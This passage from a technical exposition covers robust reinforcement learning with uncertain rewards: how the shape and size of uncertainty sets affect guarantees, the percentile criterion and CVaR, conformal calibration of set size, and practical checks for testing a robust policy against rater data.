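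Long tasks are harder, because likelihood ratios multiply from step to step. If a policy makes each of its 50 actions 10% more likely than the safe policy would, the whole sequence is 117 times as likely. A cap low enough to rule this out allows very little change at any single step.

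## Setting the size of the set and testing the policy

After fixing the shape, the designer chooses the size of the set. The usual rule is to make the set just large enough to contain the true reward with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This makes the guaranteed return trustworthy, but the set is often much larger than the guarantee requires, by an amount that depends on the shape.

### From coverage to a guaranteed return

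Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $\hat\pi$ the robust policy and $\hat J$ its worst-case return over the set $\mathcal{R}$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
r^*\in\mathcal{R}\ &\Rightarrow\ J(\hat\pi,r^*)\ \ge\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}J(\hat\pi,r)=\hat J,\\
\text{so}\quad \Pr\big(J(\hat\pi,r^*)\ge\hat J\big)\ &\ge\ \Pr(r^*\in\mathcal{R}).
\end{aligned}
$$

If the set has 95% coverage, the true return is at least $\hat J$ with probability at least 95%. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019) prove the same result for uncertain transitions in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*. The guarantee holds for a set of any shape and any way of choosing the policy, because whenever the set contains the true reward, every policy's true return is at least its worst-case return over the set.

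A guarantee can hold even when the set excludes the true reward. In the three-option example, suppose the set contains only the reward 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for C. The robust policy chooses C, with a guaranteed return of 0.5. This set almost certainly excludes the true reward, because A is very unlikely to be worth exactly 0.4, but the guarantee always holds because the estimate for C has no error. A guarantee fails only if the true reward gives the chosen policy less than its worst-case return over the set, and most rewards outside a set don't reduce the return that far.

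Petrik and Russell (2019) make this argument for uncertain transitions in *Beyond Confidence Regions*. A confidence region gives a lower bound that is valid for all policies at once, but the designer will deploy only one. For rewards, a 95% guarantee for one fixed policy requires only that the set contain some reward under which the policy's return is at or below its 5th percentile.

### Three shapes at equal coverage

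Suppose 100 state-action pairs have independent Gaussian errors, each with standard deviation 1. The squared length of the error vector is 100 on average, so a ball needs a radius above 10 to contain it reliably, and 11.2 for 95% coverage. A box has 95% coverage if each error stays within its interval with probability 99.95%, which requires a half-width of 3.5. For the same coverage, a 1-norm ball has to allow a total absolute error of about 90.

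| Set | Penalty if the policy uses one pair | Ten pairs equally | All 100 pairs equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, 95% coverage | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Ellipsoid, 95% coverage | 11.2 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 1-norm ball, 95% coverage | 90 | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| 95% guarantee for that policy alone | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The ellipsoid gives a larger penalty than the box to policies that divide their time evenly among up to ten pairs, and a smaller one to those that divide it among eleven or more. All three sets are far more cautious than the 5th percentile of each policy's own error, shown in the last row.

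The excess can change decisions in either direction. For example, the 100 pairs could be options in a single state, where one has an estimated reward of 5 and the others 0, a lead of five standard errors. The box planner always plays the best option, because all the options have the same margin. The ellipsoid planner avoids concentrating on one option, so it plays the best one only 6% of the time and spreads the rest over the other 99. This lowers the nominal return from 5 to 0.3.

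Now suppose all 100 estimates are 0 and a fallback has a certain reward of −2. The box planner takes the fallback, because every uncertain option could be as low as −3.5. The ellipsoid planner spreads its choices evenly and guarantees a reward of at least −1.1. Here the box planner is the one that gives up too much reward, since the average of 100 independent errors has a standard deviation of only 0.1.

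The difference between the shapes grows with the number of pairs. With 10,000 pairs, the ellipsoid's radius rises to 101 and the box's half-width to 4.6.

### The percentile criterion

A designer who cares about the return of one policy can ask for a guarantee on that return directly. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study criteria of this kind. The planner chooses a policy and a guaranteed return $y$ together:

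$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q},\ y}\ y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big(\langle\mu,r\rangle\ge y\,\big|\,\text{data}\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

The probability describes what the designer believes about the reward after seeing the data. If this posterior is Gaussian with mean $\hat r$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the return of any fixed policy is also Gaussian, with mean $\langle\mu,\hat r\rangle$ and variance $\mu^\top\Sigma\mu$. The highest $y$ that satisfies the constraint is therefore

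$$y=\langle\mu,\hat r\rangle - z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma\,\mu},$$

where $z_{1-\delta}$ is the standard normal quantile. This is the worst-case return over an ellipsoid of radius $z_{1-\delta}$. The radius of 1.645 for a 95% guarantee is the same for two unknown rewards as for a million, because a policy's return is a single number however many rewards contribute to it. With $\delta=0.5$, the radius is zero and the planner chooses the nominal policy.

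An ellipsoid of this size rarely contains the true reward in a large problem. With 100 independent errors, the probability that it does is less than one in $10^{58}$, but the guarantee still holds with probability 95%.

The three-option example shows how the choice of criterion can change the policy. Suppose the errors are independent and the margin of 0.6 for A and B is 1.645 standard deviations, so each standard deviation is 0.365. Under the percentile criterion, the planner plays the 56–44 mixture of A and B and guarantees 0.53 at the 95% level. The corresponding ellipse, with a radius of 1.645 standard deviations, contains the true rewards only 74% of the time. Raising its coverage to 95% would require a radius of 2.45 standard deviations, and the planner would then choose C. The designer would give up nearly half of the nominal return for coverage that the 95% guarantee does not require.

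The radius of 1.645 relies on the Gaussian assumption. Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, drop it and assume only that the designer knows the mean and covariance of the rewards. The radius then becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}},$$

which is 4.36 for a 95% guarantee, again in any number of dimensions. The formula comes from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which holds for every distribution with the given mean and variance. If the true covariance might be up to twice the estimated one, the radius rises to 6.16. Even this is well below the 11.2 that joint coverage takes for 100 Gaussian errors, although in the three-option example it would be enough to make the planner choose C.

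A less drastic alternative is to allow any reward distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of a Gaussian. Ruan and colleagues prove that the designer can handle this case by solving the ordinary percentile problem at a stricter probability. Doubt about the distribution then changes the radius of the ellipsoid but not its shape.

For other distributions, where the percentile can be hard to optimise, CVaR (the average return over the worst outcomes) is a practical substitute. Petrik shows that CVaR is never above the percentile at the same level, so maximising it over posterior samples gives a valid percentile guarantee, apart from sampling error. Using CVaR adds some extra caution. For a Gaussian posterior at the 5% level, it raises the radius from 1.645 to 2.06.

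The percentile is easier to estimate than CVaR when extreme values are common. Ruan and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from heavy-tailed reward distributions for two actions, one of which was better by a fixed amount. Ranking the actions by their estimated 10th percentile identified the better one more often than ranking them by CVaR, especially when the tails were heaviest.

### What the 95% refers to

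The percentile guarantee is Bayesian, meaning that it holds the data fixed and treats the reward as random. A frequentist guarantee holds the true reward fixed and treats the data as random, so it concerns how often the method would fail if people repeated the comparisons.

The distinction matters because the planner selects the policy using the same estimates that determine its guarantee. Suppose 100 options all have a true reward of 0, their estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 1, and the planner must choose one. The highest estimate is 2.5 on average, so subtracting 1.645 gives an average guaranteed return of about 0.9. The guarantee exceeds the true return in 99.4% of repetitions. Allowing the planner to mix options makes this failure almost certain, because it can combine many overestimated options.

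This is consistent with the Bayesian 95%, which averages over the rewards that the designer considered possible beforehand. A Gaussian posterior centred on the raw estimates corresponds to a prior that treats all rewards as equally likely, and under that prior, 100 equally good options would be extremely unlikely. If the designer instead expects true rewards to vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the posterior shrinks every estimate by 80%. The best option's typical guarantee then falls to −0.2, which is below its true reward.

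A designer who cannot justify a prior can use a frequentist set whose guarantee holds for all policies at once. For 100 independent errors, this set needs a radius of 8.3, compared with 11.2 for full coverage. The smaller radius is enough because occupancy weights are never negative, so underestimating a reward cannot invalidate the guarantee.

Neither kind of guarantee survives a bias that all the raters share.

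### Fitting the set to the decision

Most work on making Bayesian sets smaller concerns uncertain transitions, for which optimising the percentile criterion is NP-hard. Researchers use robust planning as an approximation, and its accuracy depends on the set they choose. The simplest method draws posterior samples and finds the smallest ball around their mean that contains the required share of the samples.

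Petrik and Russell alternate between planning and building the set. Their algorithm computes a robust policy and its value function, which gives the value of each state. It then builds the smallest set that yields a valid bound for every value function found so far, and plans again. It stops when the bound is also valid for the latest policy. The algorithm may never stop on its own, in which case they use ordinary posterior regions instead.

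Petrik and Russell tested the new sets on a single transition to one of five states, using 200 simulated datasets. With a permitted failure rate of 5%, guarantees from ordinary posterior regions never failed, which indicates that those regions were too large. Guarantees from the new sets failed about 5% of the time, as intended. In two full decision problems, the new sets gave tighter bounds than the alternatives, but none of the guarantees failed, which suggests that even the new sets were too cautious. Petrik and Russell suggest that sets with coupled errors would probably remove some of this caution.

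Behzadian and colleagues optimise the set's shape as well as its size. They prove that the loss from using robust planning instead of the exact percentile criterion depends on the set's width in the direction given by the values of the next states. The set's volume matters much less. In their example, a process moves to one of three states, two with a reward of 0.25 and a rare one with a reward of −1. Two sets have about the same volume, and both contain 80% of the posterior samples. The set that is half as wide in the direction of the next-state values guarantees a return of 0.16, compared with −0.06 for the other.

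Their method finds this direction by solving the nominal problem, narrows the set along it, and recalculates the size to restore coverage. Across five test problems, it reduced the gap between the guaranteed return and the best nominal return by an average factor of 2.8 with Bayesian sets and 1.6 with frequentist ones. Individual results varied widely. In a pole-balancing task, the gap fell from 77% of the nominal return to 12% with a Bayesian set, but only from 78% to 77% with the comparable frequentist one. These figures measure guarantees, so they don't show how much the policies' true returns improved.

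For rewards, the direction that matters is the policy's occupancy measure $\mu$, and one can work out the extreme case exactly. Let $\hat\mu$ be the best policy under the percentile criterion and $y$ its guaranteed return. The half-space

$$\{\,r:\langle\hat\mu,r\rangle\ge y\,\}$$

contains the true reward with probability 95%, and the worst-case return of $\hat\mu$ over it is exactly $y$. Full coverage therefore need not cost anything. But every other policy has a worst-case return of minus infinity over this set, so planning against it can only return the policy that the designer started with. A designer who narrows a set around one policy should check that the set still allows a fair comparison with the alternatives.

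*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that posterior regions can give a suboptimal policy under the percentile criterion even when their width is optimised. When the rewards are uncertain and their posterior is Gaussian, the designer can optimise the criterion exactly by solving the cone program with radius $z_{1-\delta}$.

### Measuring the trade-off for every size

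All these methods start from a chosen probability, usually 95%, but there is no mathematical reason to choose that number. Ordinary conformal methods find the set size that meets a target miss rate, which is how often the outcome falls outside the set. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (Zhou and Zhu, 2026) instead takes each size as given and estimates both its miss rate and how much worse the robust decision is than the best decision in hindsight.

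The designer needs a family of sets that grow with a size parameter and $n$ calibration cases with known outcomes. For each size, the method computes the robust decision in every calibration case, then records whether the set missed the outcome and how much regret the decision caused. If $\bar\ell$ is the average of either loss and $B$ is its largest possible value, the estimate is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\bar\ell+\frac{B}{n+1}.$$

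This estimate adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss, as in conformal policy control. If the set misses 5 of 49 outcomes, the estimated miss rate is 6 out of 50, or 12%. When calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, $\bar\ell$ equals the expected loss on average. The added case can only raise the estimate, so on average the estimate is at least as high as the true expected loss.

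A single estimate of the miss rate can still be too low. For one fixed set size, an upper limit that holds with 95% probability is about 25 percentage points above the estimate with 49 independent cases, or about 5 points above it with 1,000.

Plotting the two estimates against each other shows the trade-off in each increase in size. Once a size is chosen from the plot, the plotted estimates for it are no longer valid, because that size may look good by luck. Zhou and Zhu therefore split the calibration cases, use one half to draw the plot and choose the size, and report estimates from the other half.

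They tested the method on a linear program, a stock-ordering problem, an investment portfolio and a shortest-path problem. Three standard rules that aimed for a 5% miss rate all had few misses but high regret. Given a stated preference between misses and regret, the new method chose sizes close to the best. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the standard rules did not use that preference. The estimated curves were close to the true ones with as few as 10 to 30 calibration cases, and computing a curve took at most about five seconds. In the stock-ordering and portfolio problems, some sizes were bad choices because another size did at least as well on both measures.

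This scheme is harder to apply to learned rewards. A planning problem with one fixed reward table has a single unknown outcome, so there are no repeated cases to average. A language model faces many prompts, and each can serve as a case if a careful scorer rates all the candidate answers to it. Preference labels alone don't provide those ratings, but they could support a different loss, since the formula works for any bounded loss. For each set size, the designer could measure how often raters prefer a baseline answer to the robust policy's answer.

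### A procedure for testing the policy

No formula for the set's size protects against a wrong model, so the designer also has to test the policy. Four checks cover different kinds of failure.

*The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor) treats the choice between nominal and worst-case performance as a trade-off to examine, since worst-case planning alone can be too conservative. To examine it, the designer can compute the robust policy for several set sizes and plot each policy's nominal and worst-case returns. The designer should compute every worst-case return over the same set. Otherwise, the worst-case return falls as the set grows, even if the policy stays the same, and a rule that picks the highest worst-case return will favour sets with milder worst cases, as in the search over correlation levels.

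For the three-option example with independent errors and a standard deviation of 0.6, the results are as follows.

| Radius used for planning | Policy | Nominal return | Worst-case return at that radius | Worst-case return at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 77% A, 23% B | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 62% A, 38% B | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 56% A, 44% B | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
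| 1.1 | C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Most of the protection comes from the first small increase in radius, which lowers the nominal return by only 0.02. The policy barely changes between radii of 0.5 and 1, so the designer does not need an exact value in that range. Just above 1.07, the planner switches to C and the nominal return drops by almost half. A designer whose calibrated radius is near such a switch should collect more data before accepting either policy.

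The plot is also a check on the solver, because the nominal return of an exact robust policy cannot rise as the set grows, whatever the set's shape. If the computed curve rises noticeably, the optimisation has not converged.

The worst-case reward is worth inspecting, and it is easier to judge when translated into choices. For the 56–44 mixture at radius 1, the worst-case reward gives both A and B a value of 0.53. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would then choose A over the fallback C 51% of the time, compared with 62% under the nominal reward. About 150 comparisons of A with C would usually be enough to tell these rates apart.

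A poor fit to the data does not by itself make a worst-case reward implausible. With 100 unknown rewards and plentiful data, the log-likelihood of the true reward is typically about 50 below that of the best fit, because each of the 100 estimates is slightly wrong. The worst case in an ellipsoid of radius 11.2 is implausible because all the errors combine to lower one policy's return by 11.2 standard deviations. If the worst reward contradicts something the designer knows, such as a clear preference that raters have expressed many times, adding that fact as a constraint is better than shrinking the set in every direction.

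**The designer can test the policy by scoring it on rewards from outside the set.** These might come from reward models trained on a separate group of raters, from an independent judge, or from the designer's own list of suspected flaws. In the example, the flaw that lowers the rewards of both A and B by 0.6 lies outside the ellipse of radius 1. Under this flaw, the mixture earns 0.36, well below its guarantee of 0.53, while C still earns 0.50. The designer then has to decide whether the flaw is likely enough to belong in the set.

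The designer can check the stated probability with simulated data. This involves treating the nominal reward as the truth, simulating the same number of comparisons for each pair, refitting the model and planning again. Repeating this many times shows how often the true return falls below the guarantee. If the real failure rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no failures in 59 simulations would be under 5%, so seeing none in 59 or more suggests that the set is too large. The simulations can't detect shared bias, because the simulated raters follow the fitted model exactly.

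**New comparisons should cover the options the policy now favours.** The robust policy may favour options that were rare in the original comparisons. The most direct test is to have raters compare the new policy's choices with the baseline's. For the 56–44 mixture against C, raters should prefer the mixture's choice 61% of the time under the nominal reward, 51% under the worst-case reward and 46% under the shared flaw. With 400 new comparisons the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 46% would be about two standard errors below the worst-case prediction and would suggest that the set excludes the true reward. Raters who share the original bias would not reveal it, so some of the new judgements should come from another source.

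The designer can add these comparisons to the data, rebuild the set and plan again. Delage and Mannor's earlier paper, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, linked the percentile criterion to where to gather information. Because each new policy may visit states that earlier policies did not, the last round needs comparisons that were not used to choose the final policy.

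### Signs that the size is wrong

| Check | Set probably too large | Set probably too small |
|---|---|---|
| Policy across sizes | The fallback or reference policy, even at much smaller sizes | The nominal policy, although it relies on rarely compared options |
| Worst-case reward | Contradicts preferences that people expressed clearly and often | Hardly changes the predicted choices, although data are scarce |
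| Simulated data | The guarantee never fails, although the designer allows 5% | The guarantee fails more often than the designer allows |
| Rewards from outside the set | Policies from smaller sets do better even under suspected flaws | Returns fall below the guarantee under rewards from other raters |
| New comparisons | Win rates match the nominal prediction in every group of raters | Win rates fall below the worst-case prediction |

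No single sign is conclusive, because a planner should choose the fallback when the alternatives really are risky, and a nominal policy can also be robust if its lead is large.

If signs from both columns appear together, the shape of the set is probably wrong. In the three-option example, an ellipse with independent errors needs a radius of 1.41 to include the flaw that A and B share. At that size, it also allows A alone to fall by 0.85, which the designer may have good reason to rule out. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, a radius of 1.03 includes the shared flaw and limits the fall in A alone to 0.27.
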